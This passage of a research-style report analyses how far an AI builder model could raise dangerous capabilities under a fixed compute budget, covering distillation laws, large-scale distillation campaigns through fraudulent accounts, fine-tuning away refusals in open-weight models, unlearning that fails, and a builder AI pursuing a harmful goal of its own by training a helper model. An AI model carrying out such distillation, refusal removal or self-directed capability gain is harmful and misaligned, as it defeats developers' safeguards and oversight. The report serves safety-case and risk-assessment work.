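The scaling law describes the teacher by its loss, without separate terms for its size and training data. A large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot of training produced equally good students, as long as the teachers had the same loss.

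### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

As the teacher improves, the first term of the law falls but the student copies less accurately. Past some point the second effect is larger and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The small-budget model, with 0.3 billion parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, is an example. The table uses the constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted, so its losses aren't comparable with those from Hoffmann's law.

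| Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Compute for the same loss without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.64 | 1.4e19 FLOP |
| 2.4 | 2.55 | 2.7e19 FLOP |
| 2.2 | 2.50 | 3.9e19 FLOP |
| 2.0 | 2.47 | 5.3e19 FLOP |
| 1.8 | 2.46 | 5.8e19 FLOP |
| 1.5 | 2.57 | 2.2e19 FLOP |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the strongest teachers in the experiments had losses of about 1.9.

Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simple mathematical model in which a teacher divides limited capacity among patterns. A stronger teacher uses some of that capacity on patterns the student can't represent, which leaves less for the patterns the student can represent. A student that tries to copy this teacher learns a weaker version of what it could have learned.

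The capacity gap has also appeared in models that use tools. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse when it learned from a teacher with 14 billion parameters than from one with 4 billion. But when the training method gave less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the gap disappeared and the larger teacher produced the better student. A developer therefore shouldn't count on the gap to limit what a builder can achieve, because the builder can use a better method or pick a weaker teacher.

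### Small budgets gain the most

Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. With N_T for the teacher's parameters and D_T for its training tokens, the cost is roughly:

> FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first part is the student's training, the second is running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is training the teacher. The paper uses a slightly more exact count and considers four cases:

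| Case | Pays to run the teacher | Pays to train the teacher | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | No | No | Someone has already stored the teacher's probabilities |
| Teacher inference | Yes | No | The builder runs an existing teacher |
| Teacher pretraining | No | Yes | The builder trains a teacher and reuses its stored outputs for many students |
| Both | Yes | Yes | The builder trains a teacher for a single student |

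If the builder has to train the teacher, ordinary training gives a better student for the same total compute, or an equally good one at very large budgets, so the from-scratch estimate still holds in the last two cases. In the first two cases, distillation gives a better student when compute is limited, but ordinary training catches up once compute reaches a threshold that grows with the size of the student. The teacher's probabilities help while the student has seen little text. After enough text, the student could learn more from the text itself, and copying the teacher's mistakes holds it back.

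By the paper's own law, a 7.75-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of about 2.00 after 155 billion tokens. With a teacher at that loss, the small reference budget can, in the best case, produce a student that would otherwise take about four times as much compute. For a student of that size, ordinary training catches up with distillation only at around 7e20 FLOP, some 50 times the small budget. For the middle budget's 6-billion-parameter model, it catches up at about 4e21 FLOP, slightly less than the budget, so the same teacher no longer helps. A teacher with a loss of 1.6, far better than any in the experiments, would be worth about 2.2 times as much compute at the middle budget.

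The from-scratch estimate is therefore least reliable as a cap for the smallest budgets. The factor can also exceed four. If the builder doubles the student's size and halves its training text, the law predicts a loss of 2.40, which corresponds to a factor of about seven. Multiplying that by the allowance of 9 for two years of better algorithms gives 63, although the true total is probably lower because such gains tend to overlap.

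Running the teacher can cancel the benefit of distillation. For the small-budget student, running the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher would use about eight times the budget, so a builder with $30 would need a much smaller teacher or stored outputs.

### Learning from written answers

Distillation from written answers usually starts with a pretrained student, and a few thousand examples can be enough to improve its reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, for 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about 7 H100-hours, or $21. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 27% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 50%, and 57%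 when made to reason for longer.

That training run would have fit within the small budget, but the student's pretraining would not have. Pretraining on up to 18 trillion tokens took roughly 3.5e24 FLOP, more than three times the large budget. Much of the student's ability was already in the downloaded weights, and the 1,000 examples trained it to use that ability in long chains of reasoning.

In early 2025, DeepSeek used far more examples, fine-tuning several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 prepared with R1, its reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 73% on AIME 2024, compared with 80% for R1. The same starting model reached 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that the examples totaled 6.4 billion tokens, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Training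 a 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass takes about 1.2e21 FLOP, or a quarter of the middle budget.

Data sets like these are now public. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) used two of them, with 17,000 and 114,000 examples, to train students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If each example is about 8,000 tokens long, as in DeepSeek's set, training a 7-billion-parameter student for one pass costs about $12 on the smaller set and $80 on the larger.

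Students can also learn to act from a written record of a teacher's actions. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to complete tasks on websites by copying a teacher's actions and the reasoning behind them. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks. A student trained without the reasoning completed 33.6%, and one trained with each piece of reasoning cut off at 250 characters completed 26.8%, perhaps because it learned to stop mid-thought. So a developer that hides its model's reasoning weakens distillation but doesn't stop it, because a student can still learn a good deal from the actions alone.

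### Why no law covers written answers

Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for written answers, but say they haven't tested this. Their models learned from web text poorly suited to teaching reasoning, and most scored close to chance on a set of school mathematics problems. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the existing distillation laws as results about pretraining.

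*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closest to giving a law for later training. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempts and the teacher corrects them token by token. The paper predicts the student's best score from the sizes of both models and the teacher's score. But it covers only models from a single family, and the method needs the teacher's probabilities.

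A general law would be hard to fit. Two students of the same size can have learned very different things in pretraining, so parameter and token counts don't describe the starting point. The number of examples is also a poor measure of what they teach. Training on all 59,000 examples that Muennighoff's group had collected took 394 H100-hours instead of 7 and brought no substantial gain. The length of the answers matters too. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small students learn better from short solutions, and that even a little training on long ones can make them much worse.

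Without an applicable scaling law, a cautious developer can assume that the student will match the best available teacher at the dangerous task. This assumption is not unreasonably pessimistic, since DeepSeek's student scored within about 7 points of R1 in mathematics. Under this assumption, the bound depends on which teachers the builder can use.

### When the teacher is an outside model

If an outside model already has the dangerous skill, the builder might get help from it directly. But the outside model's developer can filter its answers or close the builder's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that such safeguards probably won't carry over to a student. Filters can keep the most dangerous answers out of the training data, though the student may still learn general skills, such as programming, that the dangerous task requires.

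Several companies reported in 2026 that others were distilling their models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom CNAS cites, estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The US agencies' advisory in September named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a campaign, active since July, to extract the private reasoning its models produce before they answer.

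Sources disagree about how much the accused companies gained. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three but makes some of China's most powerful models. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much effort on something that didn't work, but concedes that a direct measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Sokhansanj is right that the volume of exchanges is weak evidence about frontier models. A developer setting a bound on what a small builder could train has better evidence, because Muennighoff's experiment measured how much a small set of examples helped one student model.

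Developers limit distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of use, checking who their customers are, sharing information with each other and withholding their models' full reasoning. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%.

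But even a 99% cut may be too little for a safety bound. It would reduce a campaign of 16 million exchanges to 160,000, still 160 times the number of examples in Muennighoff's experiment. A builder that needs only 1,000 answers also looks much more like an ordinary customer. Price could be a bigger obstacle. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 1,000 answers of 8,000 tokens each would cost $80, more than the whole small budget. A budget stated only in FLOP leaves out this cost.

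Access limits don't stop the builder from using answers that people have already published, or teachers it can download and run. A developer relying on these limits has to show that the builder can't reach an outside teacher or a data set of its answers, for example because it works on a machine without an internet connection. Otherwise the starting materials S should include the best publicly available teacher and everything it has already written.

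### When the builder is its own teacher

A builder with no outside teacher can still train a student on the builder's own outputs. This case matters most for an inability argument, because the developer has tested the builder and found that it lacks the dangerous skill. If a student can't exceed its teacher, the student lacks that skill too.

There are good reasons to think a student can't surpass its teacher through distillation alone. Under the distillation law, a student with unlimited parameters and data ends up with exactly the teacher's loss. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives the same result in a simpler mathematical setting, where a perfect copy makes all of its teacher's errors. A student that starts from random parameters and sees only what its teacher writes gets no information about the world that the teacher didn't have. *A Functional Perspective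 on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that larger students copied more of their teachers' correct answers, but their agreement with the teachers' mistakes grew faster.

A student that imitates its teacher imperfectly can still outperform it, though. Busbridge and colleagues found that students larger than their teachers sometimes reached a lower loss than the teachers did when trained on a limited amount of data. With more data, the students lost this advantage and only matched their teachers. The paper doesn't explain how the students got ahead.

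Given more time, a search program or several attempts, a builder may also produce answers that it couldn't produce in one go, and the student can learn to give those answers directly. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this with very small models on puzzles. The teacher was a model of about 0.7 million parameters with supporting software. A student the same size as that model did worse than the teacher, but the gap narrowed with larger students and vanished in some settings. The developer should therefore compare the student with the builder's best performance using all its tools, rather than with its first answer.

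The most important counterexample is training on answers that have passed an external check. Suppose a builder has a 20% chance of solving each programming problem on any one attempt, and a computer can test each program. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 16 will succeed 97% of the time. The builder discards the failures and trains the student on the programs that work, so the training data are much better than the builder's typical output. The check supplies the missing information about which of the builder's guesses were right.

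Eric Zelikman and colleagues demonstrated this in *STaR* (2022) with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They asked it to reason through everyday questions, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, and fine-tuned the model on it. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there. After several rounds, it scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 37% for the original model reasoning from worked examples and 60% for a version fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

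Reinforcement learning with checked answers extends the same idea. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned reasoning without human demonstrations, improved from 16% to 71% on AIME 2024. In board games, where the rules are enough to check the result, DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing only against itself.

It is less clear whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. If this holds generally, a developer can estimate the student's level by giving the builder many attempts at the dangerous task and counting the task as solved if any attempt passes the check. But if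 the builder repeats the process, as AlphaZero had to do many times to progress, each new student may solve problems the previous one never could, and the estimate could be too low.

Filtering also needs some successes to start with, and collecting them takes a lot of compute when they are rare. Suppose the builder succeeds once in 100 attempts, uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 8,000 tokens per attempt. Collecting 1,000 successes then takes about 100,000 attempts and 1.6e20 FLOP, which is 11 times the small budget but only 3% of the middle one. At one success in 10,000 attempts, it would take more than three times the middle budget. A builder can partly avoid this by practising on easier problems first.

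Checks can also be wrong or incomplete. A student may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a filter that checks only the answer will keep that attempt. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tries to address this by having another model rewrite a student's successful attempts before the student trains on them.

How far a builder can get by teaching itself depends largely on the dangerous skill. In hacking, the builder can run an attack against a practice system and see within seconds whether it worked. The student may therefore surpass the builder, so a developer should measure how often the builder succeeds when it has many attempts. In biology, the final check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and costs money outside the compute budget. The builder can use simulations or written tests in the meantime, but the student will learn only what those can measure.

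## Correcting for open-weight starting points

A builder that downloads a model doesn't have to spend compute on pretraining it, because the developer already has. Qwen2.5-32B, the Alibaba model that Muennighoff's group fine-tuned for about $21, took roughly 3.5e24 FLOP to pretrain, or 250,000 times the small budget.

The from-scratch estimate ignores the head start a builder gets by downloading open weights, so it can be badly wrong. The refitted version of Hoffmann's law predicts a loss of about 1.95 for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens of text. A builder starting from random parameters would reach a loss of 2.86 with $30 and 1.96 with $2 million. If a builder with $30 downloads the trained model instead, it starts at roughly the loss it would otherwise need $2 million to reach.

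The whole budget can then go on changing the downloaded model. At six operations per parameter for each token, the three budgets buy this much further training of Qwen2.5-32B:

| Budget | Tokens of further training | Share of the original pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Small ($30) | 73 million | 0.0004% |
| Middle ($10,000) | 24 billion | 0.13% |
| Large ($2 million) | 5.2 trillion | 29% |

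More training on general text would achieve little at the first two budgets, because an extra 0.13% of compute hardly changes the loss. The builder would gain far more by training on a single target skill.

### Restating the bound

Let W be the set of models the builder can start from, c(w) the capability of a starting model w at the dangerous task, and Δ(w, B) the most that further training with budget B can add. The safety claim becomes:

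> For every w in W, c(w) + Δ(w, B) < T.

W includes a model with random parameters, so the from-scratch estimate is still in the bound as one candidate among many.

The developer can measure c(w) by downloading the same model and testing it. The test has to use a version that doesn't refuse, because a builder can easily remove refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. The framework, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight model developer Z.ai, recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

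Δ is much harder to estimate because it depends on the starting model, the skill and the recipe, and a builder may find a recipe that nobody has tested.

### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed models.

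The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

Other measures of general ability give similar figures. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

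The gap between open and closed models is probably wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability in October 2026 and found that the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

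Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. A cautious developer should still plan for the shorter lag.

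These lags show how soon a claim could expire. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills Critical in September 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind, weights with comparable skills will be public around March or April 2027. From then on, any bound set at that level fails even at a budget of zero, unless the developer can keep the builder from getting the weights. A developer who wants a bound to last two years therefore has to forecast how capable closed models will be about a year and a half from now. This forecast probably matters more than any uncertainty about training efficiency.

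The best starting model may be too big for a builder with little money. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Just loading them takes 28 H100s, which the small budget could rent for about 20 minutes. Updating every parameter with Adam would take about 220 chips. A builder can greatly reduce the number of chips by storing the weights at lower precision and using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Tse and colleagues still expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models are costly to run and fine-tune.

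A builder with $30 would do better to start from a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less before.

### Scaling laws for fine-tuning

Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much a pretrained start is worth in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. The advantage of pretraining was D_T, the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. When there was little Python to train on, they found:

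> D_T ≈ 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters fine-tuned on 3 million characters of Python, the length of a few books, D_T is about 730 million characters. Pretraining on ordinary text was therefore worth about 240 times as much Python as the fine-tuning data contained.

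In this law, a tenfold increase in model parameters multiplies the gain from pretraining by about 2.4, while a tenfold increase in fine-tuning data multiplies it by only 1.5. A builder short of specialised text should therefore look for a better starting model before more text. When fine-tuning data were plentiful, pretraining gave no advantage and sometimes made small models slightly worse, so the from-scratch estimate applies in that case.

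Biao Zhang and colleagues at Google fitted a later law in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), using models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation:

> loss = E + A / (X^α × D_F^β)

The scaling law for fine-tuning multiplies a term for the amount of fine-tuning data by a term for the starting model, which can be based on either the model's size or the amount of text in its pretraining. Because the terms multiply, fine-tuning data reduce the loss by more when the starting model is weak. A larger model helped more than extra pretraining text. But the constants differed between tasks and fine-tuning methods, so a developer can't take them from translation and apply them to hacking. The developer would have to fit a new law for each dangerous skill and each important starting model, and then convert the predicted loss into a capability.

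### Reinforcement learning and its plateaus

Fine-tuning on examples needs someone to supply them, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the results follow a curve that levels off. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the formula as:

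> r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

The pass rate r starts at r₀ and approaches a ceiling A as the reinforcement-learning compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid equal to the middle budget and b equal to 1. That budget brings the model to 45%, ten times as much compute brings it to 57%, and a hundred times as much brings it to just under 60%.

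The team fitted this curve to the early part of a training run and used it to predict the rest. The predictions closely matched the final results of a run that used 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $300,000 at $3 an hour. A developer could estimate Δ cheaply in the same way, by briefly training a starting model on proxy tasks and extrapolating.

The ceiling A applies to one recipe and one starting model, so it doesn't cap what reinforcement learning can add, and the developer still has to account for the size of the budget. Khatri and colleagues also fitted curves to published recipes, including those behind DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models. Their own recipe, ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling, at 0.61, though it only combined existing techniques. A developer who had used the highest earlier ceiling as a cap would have underestimated what those techniques could achieve together.

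The ceiling also depends on choices a builder can easily make. According to the survey, longer answers and larger batches raise it but slow early progress. A larger model helps most. A big mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

The plateau A is also only an average pass rate on problems like those in training. Two models with the same average can differ greatly on the few problems that matter for a dangerous task, and a builder that makes many attempts at a problem can exceed the single-attempt pass rate. A plateau is therefore useful for forecasting what a known recipe will do, but to turn it into a bound, the developer needs to add a margin for better recipes. That margin needs to be at least as large as the spread of plateaus among published recipes.

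### What cheap improvements have been worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate Δ in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that improve a model after pretraining and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each. Most gains were above 5x, and many were above 20x. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

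| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Same |
| Training a model to look up answers with a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | Same |
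| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on one mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science; more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | Same |

The first row is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Its fine-tuning took about 1e19 FLOP, which would fit within the small budget. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much pretraining compute.

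If these gains applied to a model like Qwen2.5-32B, a factor of 5 would make its 3.5e24 FLOP of training compute equivalent to about 1.8e25 FLOP, and a factor of 20 would make it equivalent to 7e25. Both figures are far more than any of the three reference budgets would allow for training from scratch.

But a developer shouldn't just apply a multiplier of 5 or 20 to today's open models. Davidson and colleagues relied on results published by other teams, usually the ones that had invented the techniques, and didn't have much confidence in any single estimate. They also couldn't say how far the gains add up when a developer combines several techniques. And current open-weight models already use tools, follow instructions and reason step by step, so c(w) already includes many of the gains in the survey. When Davidson and colleagues checked step-by-step reasoning on newer models, they found smaller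 gains than before.

The large factors remain plausible for a skill that the model's developer neglected. In Muennighoff's experiment, for example, the starting model had the knowledge for competition mathematics but little training in long reasoning. A model already trained intensively in the relevant skill should gain less. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for improvements nobody has found yet, so that protective measures begin below the capability level that looks hazardous today.

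### Worst-case fine-tuning

A developer can also estimate Δ by trying to make a model as dangerous as possible under controlled conditions, as OpenAI did before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a compute budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The study therefore roughly measures Δ at around the large budget.

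The team used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods on the 120-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first trained it until its refusal rate was close to zero, which did not harm its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, with practice challenges and a command line. For comparison they used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of risk in both domains.

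In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and made better use of the browser. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and beat it by one point on the other. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

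Hacking ability barely improved. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and in larger simulated networks every model scored zero without hints. Other training methods, or letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. The model had already been trained extensively as an agent, so a modest amount of specialised practice didn't fix these weaknesses.

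So Δ was small for one heavily trained model in one domain, even with a large budget and an expert team. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always add much. It suggests that a developer bounding what a less skilled builder could do can often put most of the effort into measuring c(w). But the study has gaps, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training sets were small, their supporting software was simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on specialised text. A builder could improve on all three.

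Tse and colleagues want worst-case fine-tuning to be required before any frontier open-weight release. A simulated attack by one team strictly gives a lower bound on Δ, because another team might extract more, although the paper describes such attacks as giving tighter upper bounds on a model's worst-case behaviour. The result therefore supports a safety claim only to the extent that the testers were better than the builder is likely to be. OpenAI's team probably was better in 2025, but this is no longer obvious if the builder can do AI research itself.

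The starting models have also improved a lot since then. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits on its own. Epoch AI's researchers found in October that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If a downloaded model can already do the dangerous task, the size of Δ no longer matters.

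### Removing knowledge before release

The developer of an open-weight model can try to lower both c(w) and Δ by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning can't recover knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which models pretrained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

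Safeguards added after training are much weaker. "Unlearning" methods, which try to make a finished model forget a subject, often hide the knowledge without removing it. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back. Scale AI reports that dangerous knowledge also stayed in the hidden layers of open biology models, and that common techniques could recover it.

The resistance that filtering provides depends on the builder's budget. Researchers have tested filtered models of about 7 billion parameters against up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 1.3e19 FLOP, or $27, so the tests cover only the small budget. The middle budget could pay for more than 300 times as much training on a model of that size, though the builder might run out of suitable text first.

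OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the share of several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full biology data, and found that the two performed about the same in biology. Filtering may have to be much more thorough to work, or the tests may have measured reasoning more than knowledge.

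Filtering also doesn't stop a builder from giving the built model the missing facts when it needs them, through a search engine or a folder of documents. It protects a bound only if every capable open-weight model is filtered, since the builder can choose its starting point.

### Whether a downloadable capability counts

A good reply to all of this is that if anyone can download a model with the dangerous skill, the builder model adds nothing by downloading it too, so it would be unreasonable to hold the builder's developer responsible. The risk a system adds to existing dangers is usually called marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues accept that a release adds very little of it if the same capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

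In June, Uren (2026) made a version of this argument about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren understood the agencies to believe that no one could restrict such capabilities to well-intentioned people anymore, and agreed.

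The reply changes the safety claim. The original claim was that no model within reach is dangerous. The new one compares two situations:

> added capability = best model reachable with the builder − best model the same person could get without it

Clymer and colleagues' scheme allows for this because it counts only catastrophes that would have been unlikely without the deployment's AI systems. If an attacker could easily have caused the same catastrophe by using a downloaded model directly, the builder made no difference and the scheme wouldn't count it.

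This repairs the argument when the threat is a person misusing the builder, the open-weight model reaches T without further training, and that person could obtain and run it without help. For that person, the two terms in the comparison are equal, and the developer doesn't need to estimate Δ because the danger exists at a budget of zero whether or not the builder exists.

It works less well when the open model falls slightly short of T and fine-tuning would close the gap. A skilled team could do that fine-tuning without the builder, but most people couldn't, so a builder that does it for them gives them a capability they didn't have. The builder's contribution may not last. As Tse and colleagues point out, once a capable team publishes a modified model, ordinary users can download it too.

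Even a temporary advantage can help an attacker do damage. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models spread. GLM-5.3 arrived within about five months, and Fasano and colleagues regard those months as a valuable head start for defenders. By the same reasoning, a builder that lets an attacker reach a capability five months early adds a real risk, even if everyone will have it later.

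The comparison also assumes that a person is choosing between tools. If the builder instead pursues a harmful goal of its own and trains a second model to help, it does not matter that someone else could have downloaded the same weights, because nobody would have used them for this purpose without the builder. Public weights make the builder more dangerous in this case, since they provide a skill it lacks.

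Comparing each release only to the existing baseline can also hide cumulative risk. Suppose ten open-weight releases in a row each raise the best available score on a dangerous task by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, yet together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The baseline may also include a developer's own contribution, if other companies distilled its earlier models and published the resulting models.

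The marginal-risk reply is therefore more often an argument about who is responsible for a danger than evidence that the danger is absent. If open weights have passed T, a developer can reasonably argue that restricting its own model would do little to stop human attackers. Preventing harm then falls to the companies that decide whether to publish weights, and to the defenders who fix software or screen orders for dangerous biological material.

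A developer that needs the original claim can try to control the starting materials S. A builder on a machine with no internet connection and no other model's weights can't download Kimi or GLM-5.3, and it can't have memorized another model's weights from its training text. W then contains only random parameters and whatever the developer left on the machine, which may include the builder's own weights. The developer has to show that this isolation will last the whole deployment, because a single download would undo it.

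## What AI agents have trained under a fixed budget

The corrections for better algorithms, distillation and open weights all assume an ideal builder, which picks the best recipe and wastes none of its budget. Real AI agents do worse. A developer that could measure how much worse its own model does might be able to justify a tighter bound. In 2026 several groups measured this on harmless benchmarks by giving agents a fixed amount of compute and scoring the models they trained.

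### Ten hours on one H100

Most of this work builds on *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026). *PostTrainBench* gives an agent a base model, one H100 for ten hours, and web access, and asks it to make the model score as high as possible on a given benchmark, without telling it how. At $3 an hour, the H100 costs $30 per run, which is exactly the small budget, not counting the agent's own inference.

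The four base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The seven benchmarks are AIME 2025 and GSM8K (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), GPQA (science), HealthBench (medical advice), a writing test from Arena-Hard, and BFCL, which tests function calling (writing the right command to operate another program). A full set has 28 runs, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

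These agents have a big head start over a builder that starts from random parameters. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so pretraining Qwen3-4B took about 9e23 FLOP, nearly the large budget. In ten hours on one chip, an agent can train the model on roughly 600 million more tokens. The test measures how much an agent can add to an open-weight model for $30, which is the quantity Δ in the open-weight version of the safety claim.

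To combine the benchmarks, Rank's team compares each base model with its official version, the one its developer post-trained and released:

> weight of a benchmark ∝ 1 / (official score − base score)

If official post-training adds 80 points on one benchmark and 20 on another, the second counts four times as much. With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the plain average of the shares it closes on the seven benchmarks. The first results, from March 2026, were:

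| | Weighted score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% | 0% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% | 36% |
| Official versions | 51.1% | 100% |

Putting a few examples in the prompt, with no training, achieved two thirds of the best agent's gain. Base models often produce a correct answer in the wrong format, and a little fine-tuning fixes that. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, and thought further gains would need distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

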